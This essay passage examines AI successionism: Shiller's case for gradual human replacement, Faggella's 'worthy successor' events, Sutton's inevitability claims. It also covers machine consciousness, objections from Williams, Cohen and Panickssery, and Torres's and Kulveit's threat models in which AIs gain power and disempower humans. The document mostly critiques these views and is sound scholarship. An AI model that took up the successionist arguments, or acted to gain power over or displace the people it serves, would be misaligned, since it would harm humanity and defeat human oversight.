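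This pressure would build far more slowly than the pressure to merge with AI. Voters could watch the first selected children grow up before deciding whether to allow more, and a single round of selection would leave nearly all of them within the present human range. Iterated selection would take more of them beyond that range, and ordinary people would then have reason, on Agar's argument, to fear the people who were supposed to save them. The plan also wouldn't appeal to anyone who thinks superintelligence should never exist, since its purpose is for more intelligent people to eventually build superintelligence safely.

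## Whether AI successors should replace humanity

Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter people to solve alignment because they think a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity. AI successionists think it could be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity, because AI could be a rightful heir. Few people hold this view, but some of them help build AI, and many people who would hate the conclusion accept several of its premises.

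### The case for replacement

The successionists' best argument starts from claims about value in general:

1. Lives have value because of properties such as consciousness, intelligence and the capacity for joy, whatever the creature consists of.
2. Machines could have more of these properties than people do.
3. A world with more of them is better than a world with less.
4. So a world in the hands of such machines could be better than a human one.

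This alone doesn't show that humanity should hand over the world. The philosopher Derek Shiller tries to show that it should in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that engineers will one day be able to give artificial minds every trait that matters morally, so that they can fall in love and write novels about self-doubt. He also assumes that leaving out cruelty, prejudice and ageing will be fairly easy.

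Shiller then turns to future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain now, even though a different policy would lead different couples to meet, so the people who suffer would owe their existence to the bad choice. If we may not make the future much worse for a small benefit to ourselves, Shiller finds it hard to see why we may refuse a small sacrifice that would make it much better. Land, energy and materials are finite, and artificial creatures could get more well-being out of them than humans could. He concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction.

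Shiller proposes replacing humanity gradually, without killing anyone. Each generation would have fewer human children, and the last humans would grow old among their artificial descendants. Anyone who wanted a human child could still have one. Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing" for the species to do but leaves open whether it is a duty. He also accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

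Shiller answers the obvious objections. If struggle and failure make lives deeper, engineers could build as much of both into the successors as was good for them. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had already given humans the ideal lifespan and the right amount of suffering, which is the reasoning behind Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. To the suggestion that medicine could perfect humans instead, he replies that starting again is probably easier than repairing a design not made for repair. If humans add to the world's diversity, he says, a small number of them could remain.

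An older version of the argument relies on human wickedness. In Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich blames abuse, discrimination and rape on our evolved psychology, and doubts that education can fix it. He is too pessimistic about education. The homicide rate in medieval England was at least ten times today's, and people there have evolved little since. Machines might also have human vices because developers train them on human records, which is how Amazon's recruiting tool learned to mark down women.

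### Giving up control and giving up existence

The blogger L Rudolf L separates two things that successionists may want to give up. The first is control, so that AI systems acting on their own judgement would steer society and perhaps individual lives. The second is existence as the beings whose experiences make the world matter. Giving this up means accepting a universe in which only AIs feel anything, and no human or animal does. Under a benevolent AI government ruling eight billion contented people, humans would have lost only control. Shiller's plan requires only the second loss, since people could remain in charge until the last of them died.

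Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected both losses, but at different times. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted that robots would surpass people in mind and body in about fifty years. Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or, on another view, turned itself into something new. He imagined people keeping control until about the middle of the 21st century. Robot companies would pay taxes to support everyone, the retirement age would fall towards birth, and only humans would vote. He described this as a long and comfortable retirement for the original model of the human race.

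The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs the world as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will in time gain resources and power. *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) recommends embracing succession with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

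Even if all four of Sutton's reasons are correct, they show only that succession will happen, not that it should. Death is also inevitable, yet most people go to the doctor to delay it. His point about world government describes a political situation that campaigners for a treaty want to change. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, but if most people refused to hand over power, an inevitable succession would have to be imposed on them.

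Sutton often compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* recounts that he asked a reporter whether parents would want a button that turned their child off when it misbehaved. But parents don't need such a button, because a toddler can't kill the whole family. When the reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA. Patel replied that kinship doesn't guarantee good successors, since the Nazis were human and people would be right to worry about leaving the future to descendants like them.

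Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who organises the "Worthy Successor" events, accepts both losses. According to Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines a worthy successor as something that would surpass the whole human race in ability, intelligence and staying power, and "(subsequently)" in moral value. He thinks humanity would probably fade out soon after AGI arrived, and hopes that people can arrange a "nice way of bowing out". The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from power and intelligence, but few people think that a brilliant general matters more than a slow child.

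In September 2025, three months after his San Francisco event, Faggella held another at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with staff of think tanks that shape American AI policy. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and the audience applauded loudly when he asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could take it much further.

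Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, although only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said he was content for no humans to survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and so something of the human spirit would live on. Other guests were transhumanists who wanted humanity to continue in an altered form. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the guests that AI should be a tool for human flourishing.

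An invited audience is poor evidence of how common the view is. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier believes that few people hold it but that those who do are in "stations of great influence". Google co-founder Larry Page would fit that description. Tegmark recalls Page arguing at a party in 2015 that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

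### Whether the machines would feel anything

Machines that felt nothing might still build starships and compose symphonies, but by Faggella's own account they would have lost the most precious thing in the universe. Bostrom has compared such a civilisation to a Disneyland without children. Some successionists therefore make consciousness a condition for replacing humanity. Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside* includes this condition in its title. In it, he presents the cosmologist Martin Rees as thinking that humanity is a stepping stone to minds that design their own successors.

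Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. Functionalists think any system organised in the right way would be conscious, whether it was made of neurons or chips. Shiller finds this plausible, because people already rely on animals' behaviour and how their brains work to judge that they have experiences. But supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, think an ordinary digital computer would feel nothing even if it simulated a whole brain. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked existing AI systems for features that several leading theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidates for consciousness, and no obvious technical barrier to building one.

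An AI model's claim or denial that it is conscious is not good evidence either way. A model that has learned from billions of pages by conscious people will write like a conscious person whether or not it is one. Commercial pressure makes its answers even less useful. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit points out that developers often train their assistants to deny being conscious, while chatbot personalities that claim to be conscious are better at winning people's attachment and money.

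A successionist might answer that a chance the machines would be conscious is enough to justify replacing us. Suppose their world would be ten times as good as ours if they were conscious and worthless if they weren't. Someone who multiplied value by probability would hand over the future as soon as the chance of consciousness passed 10%. If it would be a thousand times as good, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough. Hardly anyone would bet the existence of everybody's descendants on those odds, and there is no hurry. If the future could last a million years and two centuries of research would settle the question, waiting would use up 0.02% of that time. Anyone who wants the universe to contain as much value as possible should therefore want to find out whether the machines would be conscious before handing over the future.

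Research might never settle whether machines can be conscious, in which case the wait would not end. Shiller considers this doubt very reasonable, but he warns sceptics against relying on it alone. If scientists explained consciousness and found that machines could have it, a person with no other objection would have to accept replacement.

### The plastic forest

L Rudolf L doubts that successionists know what they want more of. In a parable, a woman enjoying a walk in the woods meets a Forest Successionist, who offers to replace the trees with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever she likes. She says she likes the smell, the rustling, the insects and the way plants grow. He replies that engineers can supply more of each and her fondness for real trees is backward. She can't give him a complete list of what makes the forest good, so she can't prove that he has left anything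 out.

People in the technology industry often propose a single measure of value, and complexity is a popular choice. One standard definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a thing. A page of random letters scores higher than a page of *Hamlet* because the patterns in English allow a shorter program. A universe that maximised this quantity would be noise. Entropy has the same problem, since a thin cloud of gas has a great deal of it. Faggella avoids these results by calling what he thinks matters "potentia", but naming it doesn't show that it is worth maximising.

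One reader answered the parable by describing a better forest, with trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, peaches and walnuts to pick, bears that never attacked anyone, and no mosquitoes. Loggers have cut down 96% of the old redwoods on America's west coast, so the present woods are far from perfect. The reply is fair, because the parable is an objection to maximising one quantity, which Shiller doesn't want to do. His artificial people would be loyal, funny, wise and deeply caring, and they would differ from one another more than humans do.

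The parable still gives a reason for caution about Shiller's plan. If people can't list everything they value in a wood, they can't list everything they value in human life, and engineers who worked from a list would leave things out. The reader who imagined the glowing mushrooms didn't want them in every forest on Earth. Someone who improved one forest could compare it with the others and notice what was missing, but Shiller's plan would eventually leave almost nobody who remembered what human life was like.

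The claim that more value is always better also faces an older objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that gets far more pleasure out of anything it consumes than people do. If the right thing to do is whatever produces the most well-being, people should give the monster everything, including themselves. Nozick took this as a reason to reject the theory. Shulman and Bostrom have since argued that digital minds could be like this, because they might get much more happiness than a human from the same resources. A successionist can say that people who object to giving the monster everything are merely being selfish. But most people also think that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others, and selfishness doesn't explain that, since they would be more likely to be among the five.

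Creating more value need not mean replacing humanity. Faggella hopes the successor will populate galaxies. Our galaxy alone has at least a hundred billion stars, so the machines could leave the Sun to humans and still have nearly all of them. Shiller's point about scarce resources makes sense if everyone has to live on Earth, but it is a weak reason for extinction if the machines can leave.

### Bernard Williams and the point of view of the universe

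Sutton asked Patel to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006, that no such point of view exists.

Williams agrees that humans don't matter to the universe, but argues that nothing else does either, so this can't count in favour of a rival. He holds that people can ask whether human life is important only from a human point of view. He suspects that those who look for a cosmic ranking, and then feel humbled by our place in it, have not quite stopped believing in God. Samuel similarly objects that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us".

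Williams also denies that preferring humans is like racism. Racists rarely give a person's colour as their whole reason. They say that members of the other race are stupid or dishonest, and these claims are false. "She is a human being", by contrast, is a complete reason for pulling a stranger out of a river, and it doesn't depend on her being cleverer than a dolphin.

At the end of the essay, Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens arriving to manage the Earth. They know more than we do and have no prejudices, and they conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the right question to ask anyone who urges people to accept this because the aliens' reasons are good.

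Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for defending animals, replied that people have heard this question before, in wars and racial conflicts, where people ask it to make doubters look like traitors. A white Southerner who supported civil rights in 1960 would have heard it often. Singer is right that the question doesn't settle which side is right. But the Southerner's opponents wanted to oppress other people, whereas Williams's humans only want to go on existing, and people may defend themselves without first proving that they are better than whoever wants them gone.

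Williams's argument removes one support for successionism. If the universe has no preferences, nobody can claim to be carrying them out by building a successor. But the argument doesn't rule out a human preferring the successor, as Faggella does. It would also apply to conscious machines, which would have their own point of view and could ask each other whose side they were on.

### Cohen on keeping what already exists

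Shiller anticipates the objection that humanity's value is hard to replace, but he doesn't see what the irreplaceable feature would be. The only candidate he finds is naturalness, and he considers it arbitrary to make that a chief virtue. In "Rescuing Conservatism", the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason against replacement that doesn't depend on any special feature.

Cohen argued that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. Someone who would always make the swap cares about the amount of value in the world and sees particular things only as containers for it. Most people don't treat good things that way. A museum would not burn a good painting to make room for one that was 5% better, and if it did, visitors would feel a loss despite the improvement. Cohen also wrote about things that matter to a particular person,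 such as the pencil eraser he had used since he became a lecturer in 1963. He would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for an identical one.

On Cohen's view, the fact that a successor would be better than humanity is not enough to justify replacing us. The view is also a reply to the charge of status quo bias, because Cohen doesn't claim that human beings are at the best possible level of anything. The philosopher Jacob Nebel has argued that a preference for the status quo can sometimes be fully rational, partly for Cohen's reason.

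Under Shiller's plan, everyone now alive would live out their life, and the only humans to lose would be ones never conceived. He could reply that the plan therefore destroys nothing that exists, but species, languages and orchestras exist too, and they can end without anyone dying early. If an orchestra stopped replacing players who retired, it would be gone in forty years, and its audience would be right to say that somebody had let it die. Shiller's offer to keep a token number of humans isn't much better, because most of what people do would still stop, just as most of what people did in a language has stopped by the time it has two hundred speakers.

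Cohen wanted to abolish many existing institutions because he considered them unjust, and he allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to keep something. His argument therefore raises the gain needed to justify replacing humanity, but doesn't rule replacement out. Someone who was certain that the machines would be conscious and a million times happier than people could accept his argument and still favour replacement, though with regret.

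### Loyalty and the charge of speciesism

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery concedes even more to successionists, agreeing that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required flesh and blood. She objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not let anyone kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She complains that successionists deny that this preference counts at all.

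Successionists call such a preference speciesism, by analogy with racism. Page used the word against Musk in their 2015 argument, according to Vox. Shiller thinks that attachment to our species produces the same kind of bias as attachment to our sex or race, and that a fair judge should try to set it aside. Panickssery describes her preference as hardwired by biology. One could reply that an urge being natural doesn't show that anyone should act on it, since many people have a hardwired urge to hurt those who oppose them and work hard to suppress it.

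A father who feeds his own daughter before a stranger's child isn't a bigot, although he would be doing wrong if he stole the other child's dinner. Racism is wrong largely because of what racists do to people who already exist. Refusing to build a successor does nothing to anyone, because a machine that is never built can't be discriminated against. The charge of speciesism would be much stronger if conscious machines existed and humans were mistreating them.

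L Rudolf L recommends a similar "territoriality", in which people may defend their place in the world without first proving that it is the best use of their atoms. Critics answer that this defeats itself, because if everyone may pursue their own goals, so may the founders of AI companies and the AIs. But a right to defend one's own place doesn't include a right to take someone else's. Founders who built a successor would be deciding for eight billion other people, most of whom have not been asked.

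A harder objection is about who counts as "we". One reader wrote that he feels no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, because he expects neither to share his values. Those humans would be about 400 generations away, and they might find us as strange as we find the first farmers. Another reader asked him whether he would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and a robot. The first reader answered that he didn't plan to have children, but that robots were not yet better than babies.

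Panickssery would accept a very gradual change in which each generation came from the last and approved of the next. She contrasts the evolution of chimps into humans (who in fact only share an ancestor with chimps) with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. The chimps would have lost their future even if the llamas were better than any human.

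A successionist can answer that AI is a child too, since humans made and taught it. The philosopher Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating robots with some human-like qualities could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because lives like ours would continue after we died. If people came to love such creatures as they love grandchildren, Panickssery's reason for refusing them would weaken. But people would have to meet these creatures first, and love is easy to exploit. Kulveit mentions people who already campaign for the rights of a chatbot that charmed them, and he expects later systems to be far better at charming people. Loyalty is therefore a good reason to refuse a successor that nobody knows yet, but a poor reason to try to control what happens in the year 12,000.

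Loyalty also makes Shiller's plan a greater sacrifice for existing people than he supposes. His principle applies only when that sacrifice is comparatively small, and he argues that it would be, because nobody would have to die or be lonely. But for many people the end of their family line would be one of the worst things that could happen, however pleasant their old age. Danaher's artificial offspring would console some of them, but probably not all.

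People who weren't consoled could make the plan fail, because Shiller would let them have children. Suppose 99% of people chose artificial offspring and the other 1%, about 80 million, had three children per couple. If their descendants did the same, each generation would be 50% larger than the last, and after twelve generations there would be more than eight billion humans again. A voluntary replacement would end in human extinction only if nearly everyone took part or someone stopped the rest from having children.

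### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit suggests that successionism is appealing because it removes two unpleasant feelings. Most people who work on advanced AI know the argument that it could end in catastrophe but keep building it, which is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Expecting machines to soon outdo every human achievement is also sad. If people believe the machines are our rightful heirs, the builders can see themselves as heroes on the right side of history, and the future looks good.

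On this account, successionists borrowed most of their creed. They took disgust at human cruelty from some environmentalists, the widening of moral concern from the civil rights movement, and the idea of destiny from many sources. Moravec contributed the idea that machines are our "mind children".

This may well be why the idea attracts people, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true. Kulveit acknowledges this. He believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he sets aside the question of its truth for most of the essay. One critic complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' motives before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. The critic is right, and believing that one is saving the world from extinction is also flattering. The explanation is useful mainly against an appeal to authority.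 If discomfort would lead many AI researchers to successionism whether or not it was right, the fact that some of them accept it is weak evidence for it.

Kulveit's appendix does contain arguments against the view. He accepts that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, but says successionists defend this modest claim when challenged and then write as if it applied to the successions likely to happen if nobody prevents them. He also thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, and that a wiser humanity should make the decision if anyone does. Since most people want their children to inherit the future, he expects successionists could get their way only by force or trickery.

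The last point applies more to Faggella's guests than to Shiller, who rejects force. The point about wisdom is harder for Shiller to answer. He wants a better future, so he has strong reason to let better judges choose it and to make sure the choice stays open until then.

### What people would owe to machines that can suffer

How people should treat conscious machines is a separate question from whether those machines should replace humanity. If an AI system could suffer, causing it needless pain would be wrong for the same reason that tormenting a dog is wrong. Some precautions are easy enough to take before anyone knows whether AI systems are conscious. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic allowed some of its models to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models had welfare to protect.

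L Rudolf L compares successionism with earlier extensions of moral concern, such as women's rights and racial equality, and finds that they are alike only in extending concern to a new group. Successionism includes AIs but also excludes humans, whereas giving women the vote did not require men to disappear. A person can therefore believe that some future machine matters as much as she does without believing that it should replace her.

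Political rights would be harder to share than freedom from pain. If a company could make a million copies of a conscious model in an afternoon, and each copy had a vote, the company could win elections by buying chips. Extending rights gradually, as Hughes proposes, would at least leave time to deal with this. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would deny AI systems legal personhood, which would wrong no one as long as developers obeyed its rule against designing a system that deserved it. If they broke the rule, or made such a system by accident, that system would lack the legal protection it needed.

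Moravec thought people need have few qualms about keeping "even very superior thinking machines" in bondage without a vote. Enslaving humans takes force because slavery frustrates their inherited needs, but engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role. His robot companies would be happy to die to keep within the law. This would remove the suffering, and perhaps Moravec is right that nothing else is wrong with it, but many people will feel that something is. If a government edited human embryos to produce cheerful slaves, their cheerfulness would make the crime look worse. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that anyone who creates an AI with human moral status should give it enough self-respect to value its own interests. However, a machine with self-respect might ask for its freedom, and the comfortable retirement Moravec imagined for humanity depends on its never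 doing so.

So people who wanted to keep control of machines and also treat them well would be safest if the machines were not conscious. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He feared an explosion of suffering in systems that developers could copy without limit. This reason for a ban does not depend on what humans would lose, so it would remain even if engineers proved that the machines were harmless. Successionists can reply that the ban would also prevent an enormous amount of machine happiness. That counts against the ban only if people have a reason to create happy beings, and not just a reason to avoid creating miserable ones.

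## Whether ordinary humans could survive beside posthumans or superintelligent machines

Many transhumanists wish ordinary humans no harm and expect people who refuse enhancement to go on living much as they do now, while posthumans or machines do more ambitious things. Torres calls this the coexistence view, which holds that a new posthuman species should exist but should not replace humans. The replacement view accepts both the new species and the replacement of humans. Torres thinks coexistence would turn into replacement whatever its supporters intended.

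### Torres's argument

Torres makes the argument briefly in an October 2026 article, and at greater length in an essay called "A Pro-Human Manifesto". It has four steps:

1. Posthumans or superintelligent machines come to run the world.
2. Ordinary humans then have nothing useful to offer them in technology, science, business or politics.
3. Humans still use up land, energy and materials that the new rulers could put to purposes they think better.
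4. So humans would not last long.

None of this requires hatred of humans, just as draining a marsh doesn't require a developer to hate frogs. Torres adds that the rulers might even have a moral motive, and quotes Yudkowsky as once asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Yudkowsky was only asking, but posthumans who asked the same question could act on their answer.

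Some people who hope for coexistence would willingly give power to AIs. According to Torres, people in "AI 2040", a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, hand all power to trustworthy AIs, which then build a utopia for them.

The other steps do not by themselves imply the fourth. A retired grandmother may earn nothing and live in a house that a young family could use, but her relatives don't usually get rid of her. Whether humans would survive depends on what the new rulers wanted and whether anything could restrain them.

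### Musk's "biological bootloader"

On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The post alarmed people partly because it seemed to reveal what one very powerful man wants. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally made his ultimate goal clear. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, took him to mean that people were building a successor species.

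IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk had come to see the outcome he once warned about as a possible success but still worried about safety. He gave that warning on 3 August 2014, when he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader", according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. Torres notes that Altman used the same image in 2017 to describe humanity's fate if people did not merge with machines.

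The bootloader metaphor fits either view. A bootloader does nothing once the main system is running, but it stays on the computer, which needs it for the next start. Musk's later remarks point towards coexistence. He told his biographer Walter Isaacson that he couldn't imagine humans staying in control if there were a million times more digital intelligence than biological, so he hoped that AI would be nice to us, according to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial por una razón* (2026). On 1 December he said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both develop, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). So Marcus was probably wrong about what Musk wants. But Musk accepts Torres's first step, and in these remarks his only response to the last step is hope.

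### Losing influence without an enemy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation even if nobody seized power and each AI system did what its owner asked. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that these systems can't run without human work and thought.

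In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to workers as pay, and about 70% is consumer spending, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. A firm that let AI choose its suppliers and investments might undercut a firm that waited for a manager to approve each decision. If machines did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what people wanted.

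A government that depends on taxes from workers has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Governments funded by oil have less reason to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Norway is a hopeful exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Governments also need soldiers, who, unlike obedient drones, can refuse orders. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed.

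Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruins its followers usually dies with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, have dwindled to a handful of members. If AIs could spread a doctrine among themselves, it could do far more harm without dying out.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. They compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

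The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and giving people the money, would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues still recommend such taxes, along with limits on what AI may own or decide. They expect most such limits to be stopgaps, because countries and firms that ignored them would gain an advantage.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which every change makes the next one worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people will act on what they expect from AI before it arrives, and that the resulting conflict could be more disruptive than the technology. Torres likewise suggests that an attempt to hand the world to AIs could start a war, because almost nobody wants them to rule.

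The campaigns and bills of 2025 and 2026 support Jedlička, since they are the kind of reaction he describes. But resistance is most likely to work early, while governments still need workers and soldiers, because people can't achieve anything by striking once nobody employs them. Jedlička's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that people will lose influence without a struggle, but a weaker reason to think they could regain it afterwards.

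### Why gains from trade might not buy food

Some economists would reject Torres's second step, because people would always have something to sell. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that a machine and a woman can each design electronic parts or clean solar panels:

| | Parts designed in an hour | Panels cleaned in an hour | Designs given up per panel cleaned |
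|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Woman | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The machine is better than the woman at both designing parts and cleaning panels, but it gives up far more designs than she does for each panel it cleans. If she cleans ten panels in an hour, she saves the machine six minutes, in which it can design 100 parts. The machine's owner could give her 50 of those designs in return and keep the rest. She would then have 50 times as many designs as she could have made herself in that hour.

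Now suppose that the machine uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity an hour and that anyone can copy it, so competition pushes the price of its work down to the cost of its electricity. It can do an hour of the woman's cleaning in six minutes, using 0.1 kWh, so nobody would pay her more than the price of 0.1 kWh for that hour. In an eight-hour day she could earn at most enough to buy 0.8 kWh, while her body needs about 2.5 kWh of food energy a day.

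Growing that food also takes land, which the machines could use. A frugal vegetarian diet needs roughly 1,000 square metres of good farmland. In a sunny place, a solar farm on the same plot might produce about 240 kWh a day, and anyone renting it for crops would have to match what an electricity company would pay. Leaving aside the cost of the panels, the woman's wage would rent one three-hundredth of the plot, so she would starve even though she gained from trade.

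The machine's abilities here are only illustrative, but Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the argument in general form. It starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

Y = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>

L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital such as factories, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour grows a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by only half, and technology would only have to double to make up the loss.

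Wages could rise for years because AI would speed up invention. Epoch AI expects them to fall eventually, because invention must run into physical limits while land stays scarce. If only people can work, wages can't stay below what a person needs to survive, since starvation would make workers scarce. If machines can do every job, wages can fall as low as the cost of running a machine. Epoch AI guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125.

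Other models differ on when wages would fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, finds that wages can collapse before machines have taken over every job if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, wages settle at the cost of the computing that could do the same work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that jobs such as plumbing may take so much computing to automate that people keep them for a long time. People might also prefer human musicians or nurses, but they would still need money to hire them.

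### Property and law

Epoch AI notes that its forecast concerns wages, and that people could still live well even if their wages were low. The woman in the example starves because she has to rent land. If she owned the 1,000 square metres, she could grow her own food, or rent out part of the plot for solar panels and live on the income. Plots that size for all eight billion people would take up about half of the world's cropland. But many people own neither land nor shares, so governments would have to give them land or shares before their wages collapsed.

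Horses show what can happen to workers who own nothing. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. People still keep horses for pleasure, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes, but no economic law guaranteed work for all of them. Humans start in a much better position because they own everything and make the laws.

Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have suggested that people might become too weak to defend their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its head start. That example is more reassuring than they suggest, because people can lose power and remain very wealthy. The Duke of Westminster's family, for instance, still owns much of Mayfair.

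Hanson has argued that machines would respect human property because they would need property law among themselves, and robbing humans would make other owners fear for their own property. History gives some reason to doubt that robbing one group has this effect on others. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota by treaty, but prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. White settlers didn't feel that their own farms were less secure, because the distinction between settlers and Lakota was clear to everyone.

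Machines could draw an equally clear line between themselves and humans. Enhanced people would find this harder if they appeared one at a time, as Hughes expects. If a law let them seize a grandmother's land because she had refused a gene therapy, anyone who had refused the next therapy would fear losing their own land. Property law therefore protects humans better against posthumans who come from human families than against machines.

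### Goodwill and reserved territory

Once posthumans had spread beyond the Earth, they could easily spare the resources to sustain humans if they cared about them, because the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Even machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77, although that is an equally tiny share of his fortune. He is right that a sacrifice being small isn't a reason to make it, but such a small sacrifice would require only a little goodwill.

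Sparing humans would require the machines to give up more at the start, when all their mines, factories and power stations were on Earth. This is the most worrying period, because humans would be in the way of nearly everything.

Competition might also displace the kinder rulers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that institutions which resist pressure to cut humans out will lose to those that don't. How quickly this happens depends on how much providing for humans slows growth. Suppose that two equally rich groups of posthumans share the world. One grows by 10% a year, while the other sets something aside for humans and grows by 9.9%. After a century the generous group would still have nearly 48% of their combined wealth. If it grew by only 5% a year, it would have about 1%.

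Reserves can work when the powerful want them to and the land isn't very valuable to anyone else. India forbids visits to North Sentinel Island, and the islanders, who drive strangers away with arrows, have kept their way of life next to a country of more than 1.4 billion people. They could not stop India if it changed this policy. The United States took the Black Hills from the Lakota nine years after promising them the land by treaty.

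Even well-meaning posthumans might not keep humans as they are. One who agreed with Shiller might gently encourage people to stop having children and think this was kind.

### What happened to weaker species and peoples

When humans have wiped out a species, they have usually done so without planning to. Dutch ships, for example, brought rats and pigs that ate the dodo's eggs. The number of wild chimpanzees has fallen from perhaps a million in 1900 to at most about 300,000 now, largely because people hunted them and cleared their forests. This is what one would expect from Torres's argument.

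Most animal species have survived alongside humans. Rats thrive in human cities. China protects the giant panda, which has no practical use, and the wild population has recovered to nearly 2,000. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people want to eat them, though few people would accept a chicken's life in exchange for survival.

The evidence from human history is mixed too. The American census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in 1900. In 2020, 9.7 million people gave their ancestry as wholly or partly American Indian or Alaska Native, although part of the rise comes from people describing themselves differently. Native Americans survived beside a much more powerful society that had treated them terribly, but they could work, vote and sue in that society and marry into it. Ordinary humans might be unable to do any of these things among machines.

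The first three steps of Torres's argument are plausible if machines surpass people at everything, although people might prevent the first by refusing to build such machines. The conclusion depends on the fourth, the only step in which anyone disappears, and Torres wrongly treats it as obvious. Some useless creatures survive because nobody wants what they have, and others because somebody likes them. It is therefore too strong to say that ordinary humans would die out within a brief moment. They might live on for a very long time, but only while the new rulers allowed it.

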